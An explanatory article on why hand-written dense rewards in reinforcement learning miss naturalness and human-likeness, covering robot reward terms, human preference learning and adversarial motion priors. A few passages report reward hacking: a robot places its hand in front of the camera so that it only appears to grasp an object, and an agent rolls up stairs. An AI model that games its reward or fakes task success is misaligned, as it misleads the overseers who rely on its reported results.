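# Why hand-designed dense rewards miss style, naturalness and human-likeness

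## Rewards, tasks and styles

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, for example by controlling a simulated body, a walking robot, a car or a video game character. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over millions of attempts the training procedure adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. This is convenient because the designer has to know only how to score the task, not how to perform it. A well-known drawback is that agents often learn to do the task well but in a way that looks wrong to observers or that the people around them will not tolerate, because the reward left out the manner of doing the task or scored it badly.

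### Policies, rewards and returns

At each time step the agent observes a state (for a robot, perhaps its joint angles, joint speeds and the direction of gravity) and picks an action, such as a target angle for every joint. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and it usually outputs probabilities over actions instead of a single action. The *reward function* is a separate rule that gives the agent a number r at each step. Ordinary training changes the policy to suit the reward function, which stays fixed.

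What the agent learns to maximise is the long-run total of the rewards, the *return*, and not the next reward alone. Most systems discount it. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, a paper on animating simulated characters, use the standard form, the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent acts 50 times a second. A reward one second away then counts for about 60 percent of its face value, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 percent. Because only the total matters, an awkward movement that costs a little at every step is worth learning if it brings in slightly more than it costs.

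A *sparse reward* comes only with outcomes, such as +1 for winning a chess game and −1 for losing it, with nothing for the moves in between. An agent that begins by acting at random may never reach the outcome, and so have nothing to learn from. A *dense reward* gives informative feedback at nearly every step, for example by scoring how close a robot is to its target walking speed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, treats the choice as a trade-off. A reward given only for completing the task may closely match the designer's intention but be too rare to train on, while a reward that is easy to optimise may lead the agent to do something the designer didn't intend.

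*Reward shaping* means adding terms to a reward, either to guide learning or to steer how the agent does the task. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and still lose the game. One class of added terms provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but a designer who cares how the agent does the task adds terms in order to change that policy. The usual advice is to reward what the agent should achieve and let it find the method, which works for chess because it doesn't matter how the program wins.

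### A written reward in numbers

A *written reward* is a reward function that a designer, whether a person or a language model, composes as explicit terms with weights. Here is a small one for a four-legged robot under orders to walk at speed c:

r = 2·exp(−(c − v)²/0.25) − 0.0004·T − 0.01·J − 1·G

The first term, for the task, depends on the gap between the commanded speed c and the actual speed v, and reaches its maximum of 2 when the gap is zero. The other three are penalties. T is the average squared torque at the joints, J is the squared change in the joint commands since the last step (a rough measure of jerkiness), and G is the squared sine of the body's tilt angle. The speed term and the torque weight follow *Shape Your Body* (2026), a study of robot body design. The jerkiness term follows *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), which includes an experiment in teaching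 a four-legged robot to walk on two legs. The tilt weight is invented for this example.

If the command is 1 metre per second and the robot reaches 0.9, the speed term is 1.92. If the torques average around 10 newton-metres, T is 100 and subtracts 0.04. A J of 1 subtracts 0.01 and a tilt of ten degrees subtracts 0.03, leaving a reward of 1.84 for the step. At half the commanded speed the speed term would be only 0.74, and for a robot standing still it would be about 0.04. The reward is dense because every small gain in speed immediately raises the score. The penalties together come to less than a twentieth of the speed term, so an agent that could gain a little speed by lurching would often score higher by doing so.

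Published rewards are longer. The one in *Shape Your Body* has 23 terms, 19 of which the paper calls regularization penalties. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with World Model Reconstruction* (2025) includes penalties for leaning, stumbling, sliding a foot along the ground, and having both feet in the air. Different bodies also need different lists. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) uses one set of weights for three four-legged robots made by Unitree, and another for the company's H1 humanoid, with separate entries for the hip, torso and arm joints.

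The constants inside reward terms need tuning as well as the weights. *Around the World* (2026), which trains a 270-gram four-legged robot, uses the same exponential form for the speed term but with 0.005 in place of 0.25. An error of 0.1 metres per second reduces the speed term by 4 percent in the example above, but would reduce it by 86 percent with the smaller constant.

Penalties can also be too large. If they outweigh the task term, a robot gets the highest total reward by falling over at once, because that ends the trial and stops the penalties. Instead of adding the penalties to the task reward, *Walk These Ways* (Margolis and Agrawal, 2022) multiplies the task reward by exp(0.02 × penalties), where the penalties are a negative number. Progress on the task then always increases the total, and increases it more when the penalties are small. *Shape Your Body* uses the cruder method of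 setting the main sum to zero whenever it would be negative.

### What the agent does and how it does it

The *task reward* is the part of a reward that specifies what the agent should achieve. The *style reward* is the part that specifies how, and it can be written by hand or learned from data. Peng and colleagues put the two side by side:

total reward = w₁ × task reward + w₂ × style reward

with both weights at 0.5 in their task experiments. They consider the task part fairly easy to design and the style part exceptionally hard.

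In written rewards, the line between task and style is partly a matter of labelling. *Around the World* groups its terms under "tracking and task" and "posture and style", and counts the time the feet spend in the air as task, along with forward speed. *Shape Your Body* lists its air-time term among the regularization penalties. Both choices are reasonable, because a robot has to lift its feet to get anywhere, and how long it keeps them up is also a large part of how its walk looks.

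The need for some kind of style reward is clearest when the task reward doesn't distinguish between different ways of doing the task. Margolis and Agrawal point out that a command to walk over flat ground at a given speed constrains only the body's velocity. One robot can creep along with its torso near the floor, while another can stomp with its torso high, swinging its feet well clear of the ground. If both hold the commanded speed, both receive the full task reward, so that reward favors neither gait. The difference still matters because the creeping robot can pass under a bar and the stomping one can climb stairs.

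Their experiments come close to this ideal tie. They trained a single policy in simulation that takes the desired gait as an input. They then measured how much of the available speed reward each gait earned on flat ground and how much mechanical power it used. In a trot, diagonal pairs of legs move together, and in a pace, the legs on each side move together. In a bound, the front pair alternates with the rear pair, and in a pronk, all four feet leave the ground at once. The last row of the table shows a separate policy trained with the same method but no prescribed gait.

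| Gait | Share of maximum speed reward | Power at 1 m/s (watts) | Power at 3 m/s (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 0.95 | 24 | 98 |
| Pronk | 0.94 | 43 | 112 |
| Pace | 0.91 | 25 | 99 |
| Bound | 0.88 | 39 | 127 |
| None prescribed | 0.96 | 35 | 102 |

Trotting and pronking are nearly level on speed, though a trotting dog looks very different from one bouncing on four stiff legs. The gap on turning is somewhat wider, at 0.89 against 0.85. The power columns show that pronking at 1 metre per second uses almost twice the power of trotting, so a large enough energy penalty would favour the trot, which is also the gait most people expect to see. But the penalty matches that expectation only because of the two gaits being compared. It would also favour any movement that used less energy than the trot, however odd it looked.

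Such penalties often serve purposes other than appearance. Margolis and Agrawal include theirs mainly to keep the robot stable and to make a policy trained in simulation work on a real robot. Their policy with a prescribed gait did slightly worse on speed overall than the one without a prescribed gait, and the gap was greatest when the robot had to run fast and turn hard at the same time.

### Naturalness, human-likeness and social acceptability

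People who complain about an agent's manner may mean several things. *Naturalness* is how closely a movement matches what observers expect of a body doing that task. *Human-likeness* is how closely behaviour resembles that of people, as judged by human raters or measured by statistical comparison with human data. *Social acceptability* is whether the people affected by the behaviour consider it within their norms. The literature does not always distinguish these terms. Kruse, Pandey and colleagues define naturalness as similarity to humans in low-level behaviour in *Human-Aware Robot Navigation*, a survey of robots that move among people. That definition works for a humanoid but less well for a four-legged robot, which nobody expects to walk like a person.

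Expectations about movement can be quite specific. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) describes a humanoid that finishes its task but moves at the same speed through the easy and difficult parts, or hesitates for no visible reason. People nearby can no longer tell what it is about to do, and the paper argues that they trust it less as a result. Expectations also differ between observers. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters watched the same recordings. Their scores for whether the agent had completed the task correlated at 0.83, but their scores for whether it had done so naturally correlated at only 0.54, even though both raters were co-authors of the paper. *Defining Preferred and Natural Robot Motions in Immersive Telepresence* (2021) found that some viewers thought a robot's speed was natural but its turns were too sharp on the same path. It warns that a roboticist's idea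 of natural motion may differ from the public's, and recommends asking the public.

Human-likeness looks easier to measure, because there are human data to compare with. *Learning Accurate, Comfortable and Human-like Driving* (2019) cuts records of human driving into half-second windows and sorts them into 75 clusters of similar manoeuvres. A driving model's score is the percentage of its manoeuvres that fall in the same cluster as the human driver's at the same moment. Such a score may not match what people notice. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 participants judged a robot arm's handwriting and then rated what had influenced them. The position of the strokes averaged 3.71 out of 5 and their sequence 3.57, while speed was lowest at 2.81. The study was small and did not involve driving, but it suggests that a statistic can give weight to features that have less influence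 on human raters.

Social acceptability depends on conventions, many of which have nothing to do with efficiency. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, note that without a norm there is no reason to prefer driving on the left or on the right. A reward term for speed or energy therefore won't lead an agent to the local rule. Norms also change with the situation. For example, a hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor may be less polite than one on an ordinary errand. A hand-written reward would need weights that change with the context to reflect this.

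Each of the three qualities can occur without the others. A four-legged robot that trots evenly down a corridor and straight between two people in conversation has a natural gait for its body, but it does not move like a human and it is rude. An automated car that learned from people who text at the wheel would have only human-likeness. In survey figures from the American motoring club AAA Northeast (2025), 94 percent of respondents called texting or emailing while driving extremely or very dangerous, but 28 percent had texted while driving. A car that copied those drivers' drifting and late corrections would match human data, but it would not move as anyone expects a well-driven car to move, and the same respondents would object to it.

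A subtler case is behaviour that is acceptable but neither natural nor human-like. Hallway experiments reviewed by Kruse and colleagues come close to an example. A wheeled robot moved aside by one of three distances as it passed people walking the other way. Participants generally felt more comfortable when it passed wider, but on a few occasions they judged the widest distance unnatural. This is only a near example because feeling comfortable with behaviour is not quite the same as finding it within the norms, though the two are close in a hallway.

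### Where information about style can come from

A designer can write style into the reward as explicit terms. According to Peng and colleagues, terms for symmetry, stability and low effort make simulated movement more realistic, but they do not suit every behaviour, and the designer may have to rebalance them for each new task. Style can also come from *demonstrations*, recordings of the desired kind of behaviour, such as motion capture or a driving log. One method trains a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the recordings, and uses its score as the style reward. People can also judge the agent's behaviour, and the designer can turn their judgements into a reward or use them to choose between trained policies.

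Demonstrations can replace the reward altogether. In *behavioural cloning*, a form of supervised learning, the designer trains a policy on recorded pairs of states and actions to do what the demonstrator did in each state. With few recordings, the policy tends to drift because small errors lead it into situations that no demonstrator encountered. The method also does not apply directly to motion capture, which records how a body moved but not the commands that moved it.

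## Simulated humanoids that score well and move unnaturally

A simulated body can fall over a million times without damage, so researchers can give it a simple reward and see how it learns to move. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) did this on a large scale at DeepMind in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*. Designers at the time usually tuned a walking reward by hand until it produced the gait they wanted, and a slight change to the reward could ruin the result. The DeepMind team kept the reward simple and made the ground difficult instead. They expected a sound gait to outperform a freakish one by a wider margin on varied ground than on flat ground, so that training would favour the sound one.

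They used three bodies. The planar walker is a two-legged figure that can move only within a vertical plane, with six powered joints. The quadruped has eight powered joints and the humanoid 21. The courses contained hurdles, gaps, hills, walls to walk around, and platforms to jump onto or duck under, and every trial brought a new course. The humanoid's reward at each step was

r = min(v, 4) − 0.005·(v² + w²) − 0.05·y² − 0.02·‖u‖² + 0.02

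where v is forward speed in metres per second, w is sideways speed, y is the distance from the middle of the track, and ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared control signals at the joints. The cap on rewarded speed was usually 4, and the constant 0.02 pays the agent for each step in which it has not fallen.

Suppose the humanoid runs at 3 metres per second down the middle of the track with every control signal at 0.5. It earns 3 for speed and loses about 0.13 on all the other terms combined. Only the control penalty affects how the arms move. Driving three arm joints with a signal of 1 reduces the reward by 0.06 a step, which the agent recovers by running about 0.06 metres per second faster. The main constraint on posture was the rule for ending a trial. In some runs a trial ended when the humanoid's head came within 0.9 metres of its feet, and in others when it came within 1.1 metres of the ground.

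The experiment produced skills that the reward did not specify. The planar walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. The quadruped learned to turn left and right around walls, although it was rewarded only for going forward. Both bodies learned much the same behaviour in every training run. The humanoid moved very differently across runs that differed only in their random starting points, and Heess and colleagues describe many of its gaits as "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". Some of the odd gaits also scored badly, which suggests that training had got stuck, but others scored as well as the more normal ones.

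For each terrain, the team also obtained several humanoids that scored well and looked good. The reward therefore allowed a natural gait but didn't require one, and somebody had to watch the videos to find it. Varied terrain favors one gait over another only to the extent that they differ in how well they get over obstacles, and a runner can clear a hurdle with its arms in almost any position.

### A backflip written by hand and one learned from comparisons

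Forward speed is at least easy to measure. A backflip is easy to recognise but awkward to put into a formula. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an attempt with Hopper, a standard simulated robot made of a torso on a single leg. The team spent two hours writing a reward, which comes to

r = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05s)

Here b is the speed of backward rotation, h the height of the torso, p the mechanical power at the joints and s the speed of backward travel. Because b multiplies everything, height and effort add nothing unless the robot is rotating. Most hand-designed rewards penalize effort, but this one increases with it, presumably because a flip needs a hard push. The reward has no term for the landing.

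The alternative was to learn the reward from human judgements, with a method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out in full. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the one that comes closer to a backflip. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a reward to every moment of each clip. If R₁ and R₂ are its totals for the two clips, the method takes the probability that the person prefers the first to be

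exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

so a lead of 1 means a 73 percent chance and a lead of 3 means 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices people actually made come out as likely. Meanwhile ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy on the current reward model, and the improving policy supplies new clips. The system trains several reward models side by side and asks the person about the pairs on which they disagree most.

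After about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. By then the agent had gone through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The hand-written reward also produced a backflip, but OpenAI calls that one "a lot less elegant".

This is weak evidence about style. Members of the research team wrote the reward, gave the judgements and compared the results, which were two short animations. Another two hours of work on the reward formula might have closed the gap. The evidence that the method saves effort is more convincing, though it excludes the work of building the method.

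Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, whose standard reward already contained a bonus for staying upright. Contractors compared clips under instructions to prefer a robot that was "standing upright". Ant learned better from their judgements than from simulated judgements computed from the standard reward, although the human result comes from a single run. The team also removed the usual torque penalties from their simulated tasks because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. Designers often use low torque as a stand-in for natural movement, but viewers respond to torque only indirectly, if at all.

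Learned rewards can also fail. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. When Christiano and colleagues collected judgements only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring, and the rallies went on indefinitely.

The form of the reward model can matter too. *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught Hopper a double backflip from 300 human judgements, using a reward model that accounts for the history of the movement. A reward model that used only the current moment failed, because the reward has to depend on how many turns the robot has already made. OpenAI's hand-written formula is also limited to the current moment.

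### One task reward, with and without human motion data

Unlike these two studies, *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), from UC San Diego, New York University and Meta, includes outsiders' opinions of the movement. It compares two ways of controlling a simulated humanoid with 56 joints, using the same task reward for both. The first is TD-MPC2, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns to predict the consequences of its actions and plans a few steps ahead. It is trained end to end, mapping the humanoid's sensor inputs directly to commands for all 56 joints.

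The second, called Puppeteer, splits the job between two agents, each a copy of TD-MPC2. The lower agent first learns to follow 836 clips of human motion capture by tracking the positions of the head, hands and feet, and is then frozen. The upper agent learns the task and can act only by giving the lower one target positions for those body parts. The task reward has no term for style, so the human-like movement comes from the lower agent, which was trained mostly to imitate people.

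In five of the eight tasks, the humanoid uses camera images to run along a corridor, jump hurdles, jump gaps, go around walls or climb stairs, and its reward is proportional to forward speed. The other three tasks (standing, walking and running) use no images. A trial ends after 500 steps, or earlier if any part of the body except the feet touches the floor. That rule already has some of the effect of a style reward, since TD-MPC2's behaviour became highly unrealistic without it.

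TD-MPC2 and Puppeteer earned similar returns on seven of the eight tasks. TD-MPC2 did better on the stairs by what the paper calls rolling up them, while Puppeteer walked.

In the user study, 46 undergraduate and graduate students each watched ten pairs of clips, two pairs for each of the five visual tasks. Each clip lasted about ten seconds, and the two controllers appeared in random order. The students chose which movement looked more "natural" and "human-like", or rated the two equal. According to the paper's appendix, they chose Puppeteer in 449 of 460 answers (97.6 percent), rated the clips equal in nine, and chose TD-MPC2 in two. The main text gives different figures, with 4 percent for equal and zero for TD-MPC2. It also describes the preference as especially strong on the stairs, but by the appendix counts it was weakest there, at 86 of 92 answers.

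The Puppeteer study also reports two measurements from the hurdles task that could stand in for the raters' judgments. Over the course of training, Puppeteer's trials lasted 101 steps on average and TD-MPC2's lasted 71. At the end of training, Puppeteer's torso was 96 centimetres above the ground on average, compared with 86 for TD-MPC2. Both differences agree with the students' judgments, but trial length largely measures how early in training the agent stops falling over. Torso height can reveal a crouch, but it doesn't measure arm movement or the rhythm of the steps. Adding it to the reward would probably make the agent run more upright, but wouldn't ensure that it ran like a person.

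### A policy for any reward, drawn from human movement

Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. They compared TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that they trained from scratch for every task, with their own method, FB-CPR, which trains once and then takes each new task as a prompt, much as a language model does.

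FB-CPR first trains a family of policies before any task is specified. A list of 256 numbers, z, selects one policy. One network, B, converts any state s of the body into such a list. Another, F, takes the current state, an action and z, and its output indicates which states that policy will visit. Training fits the two networks together so that, for any reward r, the long-run value of an action is approximately F·z, where z is the average of B(s)·r(s) over many states. To set a task, the user writes a reward function. The program applies it to a stored sample of states, averages B(s)·r(s) to get z, and runs the matching policy without further training. The motion data, 8,902 unlabelled clips totalling about 29 hours, shape the policies during the first stage. The program gives each clip a z by averaging B over the clip's states. A discriminator that evaluates each state together with its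 z then supplies a style reward, as in adversarial motion priors, which draws each policy towards the recorded movements that its z represents.

The test covered 45 hand-written reward functions, for tasks such as moving at a set speed, raising one arm, crawling or doing a handstand, and 50 goal poses for the humanoid to reach. On the reward tasks, TD3 had an average return of 250 and FB-CPR had 152, or 61 percent of TD3's. TD3 reached the goal pose in 95 to 98 percent of trials (the paper's tables differ), and FB-CPR did so in 48 percent.

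Fifty human raters then compared videos of the two agents doing the same task, without knowing which was which. They judged separately whether each agent had completed the task. On the written rewards, they found the two about equally successful, despite the large gap in return. On the goals, the paper's main text and appendix disagree. The main text reports that TD3 was more successful, although raters counted 11 percent fewer successes for it than the computed figure and 6 percent more for FB-CPR. An appendix reports a higher success rate for FB-CPR. The main text is easier to believe because the computed rates were so far apart.

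The raters also said which agent moved more like a human, and could answer both or neither. On the written rewards, they chose FB-CPR in 83 percent of cases and TD3 in 4 percent. On the goals, they chose FB-CPR in 69 percent and TD3 in 6 percent, and rated the two equally human-like in another 20 percent. They sometimes found FB-CPR human-like on a task they thought it had failed, so they were evidently not just judging whether it had succeeded.

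Most of TD3's rewards partly addressed style by penalizing strong control signals, which Tirinzoni and colleagues describe as a common way to stop agents from learning rapid, unnatural movements. They had also given the simulated body more natural joint ranges. Even so, raters rarely preferred TD3's movements. FB-CPR cannot use the control penalty because it computes z from states alone, so any restraint in its movements comes from its first stage of training.

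### What the raters saw

Students in the Puppeteer study were asked which clip looked more like the behaviour of a real human. This question does not separate naturalness from human-likeness, and the answers only compare one clip with another. The 97.6 percent result means that nearly everyone saw a difference in the same direction, but a stiff, slightly wrong walk would beat rolling as surely as a perfect walk would. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that their FB-CPR method sometimes produces unnatural movement, particularly when the humanoid is falling or standing.

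The choice of baselines also matters. TD-MPC2's reward for the five filmed tasks was only forward speed, so its defeat is weak evidence about a reward with twenty carefully weighted terms. TD3's rewards were slightly more detailed, but nobody had tuned them for appearance. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained three TD3 agents for each task and showed raters the one with the best score. Heess and colleagues had found that runs that performed equally well could look very different, so a designer who cared about appearance might have picked another of the three.

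The raters in these studies watched short videos of a simulated humanoid rather than encountering one in person, so they judged how its movement looks and didn't assess social acceptability.

### Whether a lower return is a loss

In both comparisons, the more natural agent sometimes got a lower return. This could mean that natural movement lowers performance, or that the reward favoured something its designers did not want. The second explanation seems right for the stairs task, where the paper describes TD-MPC2's behaviour as reward hacking, meaning that the agent collects reward in a way that defeats its purpose. However, rolling did move the humanoid forward faster, and the reward measured only forward speed, so the behaviour would suit a designer who needed the fastest way up. On the other seven tasks, Puppeteer moved more naturally and got about the same return. Since both controllers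 use the same algorithm and task reward, these results are better evidence that natural movement need not reduce return much.

FB-CPR's shortfall is harder to interpret because it varies so much between kinds of task. The last column of the table shows the ratio of the two returns, averaged over the tasks in each group.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | TD3 return | FB-CPR return | FB-CPR as share of TD3 |
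|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 274 | 245 | 0.89 |
| Moving upright | 8 | 251 | 219 | 0.87 |
| Poses on the ground | 6 | 275 | 194 | 0.71 |
| Moving in a low posture | 4 | 271 | 179 | 0.67 |
| Raising the arms | 9 | 267 | 153 | 0.57 |
| Crawling | 8 | 211 | 75 | 0.48 |
| Rotating | 6 | 252 | 108 | 0.40 |
| Jumping | 1 | 91 | 35 | 0.38 |
| Handstand | 1 | 251 | 41 | 0.16 |

A badly written reward can't explain the handstand result of 16 percent, because the agent mostly can't do a handstand. The same is true of many of the goals. FB-CPR never reached any of the three sitting poses, while TD3 reached them every time. Tirinzoni and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles with tasks far from the motion recordings, including movement on the ground.

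Part of the gap also has nothing to do with style. TD3 trained separately for each task, while FB-CPR used one network for all of them, with no further training. Enlarging that network from 25 million to 288 million parameters raised its average return from 152 to 180 and its success on goals from 48 to 66 percent. The larger network still learned from human movement, so at least that much of the original shortfall was not caused by moving like a person.

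For upright movement, where FB-CPR earned 87 percent of TD3's return, the reward itself is more suspect. The reward is higher when the humanoid keeps its speed within a narrow band around a target and uses weak control signals. Raters who read a plain description of the task and then watch a video can hardly check either, which may be why they saw no difference in success. The extra return may still matter. Someone who needs a robot to hold exactly 2 metres per second, for example, should trust the reward over the viewer.

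Tirinzoni and colleagues also tried deliberately incomplete rewards, written as a person might describe the task to someone else. The running reward is 1 when the square of the horizontal speed is above 2 (a speed above about 1.4 metres per second) and 0 otherwise. It does not depend on direction, posture or use of the legs. TD3 satisfied it with completely unnatural movement. FB-CPR ran straight ahead, probably because most of the people in the recordings had run that way.

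In another pair of tasks, the humanoid was rewarded for standing with its right ankle above 0.5 metres in one and above 1.2 metres in the other. Holding the ankle above 1.2 metres would have satisfied both rewards, but FB-CPR lifted it only as far as each task required. Most people would do the same, though the reward for the 0.5-metre task doesn't favour a smaller lift.

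## Adversarial motion priors: learning the style reward from motion clips

A designer who wanted simulated humanoids to run naturally could add reward terms for arm swing, stride length and posture, but would then have to know what values those terms should favour. Peng and colleagues observe that examples of natural motion are easy to find, but the properties that make it natural are hard to identify. Nobody has a formula that scores every natural walk high and every unnatural one low. Peng and colleagues' method, the adversarial motion prior (AMP), learns the style reward from recordings and leaves only the task reward to the designer.

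Motion tracking, which animators already used to learn from recordings, rewards a character for matching a specific pose from a specific clip at each moment. It copies single clips well, but with a large collection, another program has to select which clip the character follows, and building that program and labelling the clips takes a lot of work. A character that has to dribble a ball or avoid an obstacle must also depart from every recording. Peng and colleagues therefore wanted a score for how much a movement resembles the collection as a whole.

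### Generative adversarial imitation learning

AMP adapts the method from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), which builds on generative adversarial networks. In those networks, a generator produces images, a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs, and the generator learns to fool the discriminator. In imitation learning, the agent's policy replaces the generator and the demonstrations replace the photographs.

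The older approach was inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function under which the demonstrator does better than any other policy. Many versions need a lot of computation because they repeat a full run of reinforcement learning each time they revise the reward. Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning amounts to matching how often the agent takes each action in each state to how often the demonstrator does. An algorithm can therefore try to match these two distributions directly. An exact match is a bad target when there are few demonstrations, because the agent would have to avoid every state missing from the recordings, so Ho and Ermon chose a distance between the distributions that penalises mismatches smoothly.

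The discriminator D takes a state s and an action a, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the demonstrations. (Ho and Ermon label the two sources the other way round; the formulas here follow Peng and colleagues.) Training minimises

loss = −E_demo[log D(s, a)] − E_agent[log(1 − D(s, a))]

where E_demo is an average over recorded pairs and E_agent an average over the agent's own. The loss is small when D is near 1 on the recordings and near 0 on the agent's behaviour. The agent's reward is

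r = −log(1 − D(s, a))

so a pair with D = 0.1 earns 0.11, one with D = 0.5 earns 0.69 and one with D = 0.9 earns 2.30.

Suppose a pair occurs with frequency p in the demonstrations and q in the agent's behaviour. The best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + q), and its loss is then 2 log 2 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS = KL(p ‖ m) + KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q)/2

Here KL(p ‖ m) is the average of log(p/m) over pairs drawn from p. The divergence is zero only when p and q agree everywhere. The agent gains when the discriminator fails, so its training pushes the divergence towards zero. At zero, the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 for every pair. The proof describes the goal of training, which the networks don't fully reach in practice because both are only partly trained at any moment.

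Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from agents they had trained on the tasks' standard written rewards. On a simulated humanoid, the imitator matched the demonstrator's score with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never passed 60 percent of that score. However, cloning needed less data on a simple reaching task, and the adversarial method needed about as much simulated practice as training the demonstrator had taken. The tests measured only scores, so an imitator that perfectly copied an awkward demonstrator would have done just as well. According to Peng and colleagues, when other researchers applied the method to human motion capture, it produced clearly worse movement than motion tracking did.

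### What AMP changes

Motion capture doesn't record the actions that this discriminator needs, so AMP instead gives it two consecutive states, s and s′, following *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018). In AMP, the states are a thirtieth of a second apart. A simulated body may not be able to reproduce an actor's transition exactly, because its weight and strength differ from the actor's, but Peng and colleagues found that the discriminator still gave useful guidance.

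They also replaced the loss. The logarithmic version usually passes the discriminator's output through a curve that flattens near 0 and 1. If the discriminator is winning easily, a small improvement in the movement barely changes the output, and the policy has little to learn from. AMP's discriminator instead learns to output 1 for transitions from the clips and −1 for the agent's:

loss = E_clips[(D(s, s′) − 1)²] + E_agent[(D(s, s′) + 1)²]

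The style reward is

style reward = max[0, 1 − 0.25·(D(s, s′) − 1)²]

which is 1 when D is 1 and 0 when D is −1 or lower. The corresponding distance between distributions is the Pearson χ² divergence, which uses squared differences in place of logarithms and is also zero when the two match. An ideal discriminator with this loss outputs (p − q)/(p + q). A transition that is equally common in the clips and in the agent's behaviour therefore gets a D of 0 and a style reward of 0.75. A perfect imitator earns 0.75 a step and not 1, because the discriminator can no longer tell it from the actors.

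Peng and colleagues gave the discriminator a short list of features instead of the full state: the velocity and rotation speed of the pelvis, the angle and speed of every joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. All are measured relative to the character's body, so walking north and walking east produce the same features. The list leaves out the ball, the target and the commanded speed, so the clips don't need task labels and can serve several tasks.

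Three further changes make the training more stable or easier. A gradient penalty adds

(10/2)·E_clips[‖∇D‖²]

to the discriminator's loss, where ∇D is the slope of D with respect to the features. If D slopes steeply at a recorded movement, the policy has an incentive to move past it, and then back again when the discriminator adjusts. The penalty flattens D at the recorded movements. A replay buffer stores 100,000 of the agent's earlier transitions, so that the discriminator does not adapt only to the agent's latest habits. Finally, each trial starts from a pose and velocity taken at random from the clips. A character learning a backflip will sometimes start upside down in mid-air, and can practise the landing before it has learned to take off.

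### The combined reward in numbers

The total reward is half the task reward plus half the style reward. For example, two characters might both have to move at a target speed. One runs with flailing arms but holds the speed almost perfectly, so it gets a task reward of 0.95, but the discriminator outputs −0.8. The other walks well but is slightly off the speed, so it gets a task reward of 0.85, and the discriminator outputs 0.4.

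| | Task reward | D | Style reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flailing runner | 0.95 | −0.8 | 1 − 0.25 × 1.8² = 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Walker | 0.85 | 0.4 | 1 − 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.91 | 0.88 |

The runner scores higher on the task reward alone. With an ideal discriminator, a score of −0.8 would mean that the runner's transition is nine times as common in the agent's behaviour as in the clips, and a score of 0.4 would mean that the walker's transition is a little over twice as common in the clips as in the agent's behaviour. The result does not depend much on weighting the two rewards equally, because the walker stays ahead until the style weight drops to about 12 percent of the total.

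These scores can change during training. If the agent keeps walking this way until the walk's transitions are as common in its own motion as in the clips, D falls to 0 and the walker's total falls to 0.80. The reward for a given movement therefore depends partly on the agent's recent behavior, which is not true of any formula in the earlier sections.

### One training iteration

For a humanoid learning to move in a commanded direction, one round of training goes as follows.

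1. The program puts the character into a random pose from the clips and draws a direction and a speed between 1 and 5 metres per second.
2. Thirty times a second, the policy reads the body's state and the command and outputs target angles for the joints. The physics simulation, which runs at 1,200 steps a second, moves the body accordingly.
3. After each policy step, the program computes the task reward, passes the features of the last two states to the discriminator, converts its output into a style reward and records the weighted total. If anything except a foot touches the ground, the trial ends and a new one begins. Peng and colleagues switch this rule off for tasks such as rolling.
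4. After 4,096 steps, or a little over two minutes of movement, the discriminator trains on batches of 256 transitions from the clips and 256 from the replay buffer.
5. The policy then trains on the recorded totals with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy. A separate network, which estimates future reward, trains at the same time.

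A policy needs 100 to 300 million steps, or roughly 24,000 to 73,000 rounds and 39 to 116 days of simulated movement. This took 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores.

### What the characters learned

Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements), a Tyrannosaurus with 59 and a dog with 64. The table covers the experiments that combined a task with a style. The lowest possible return is 0 and the highest is 1.

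| Task | Motion clips | Seconds of clips | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a direction and speed | Walking, jogging and running | 434 | 0.90 |
| | Walking only | 230 | 0.46 |
| | Running only | 204 | 0.63 |
| | Stealthy walk | 137 | 0.89 |
| | Zombie walk | 18 | 0.94 |
| Go to a location | Walking, jogging and running | 434 | 0.63 |
| | Zombie walk | 18 | 0.50 |
| | Tyrannosaurus locomotion | 11 | 0.36 |
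| Dribble a ball to a location | Walking, jogging and running | 434 | 0.78 |
| | Zombie walk | 18 | 0.60 |
| Walk up to a target and hit it | Walking and punching | 248 | 0.73 |
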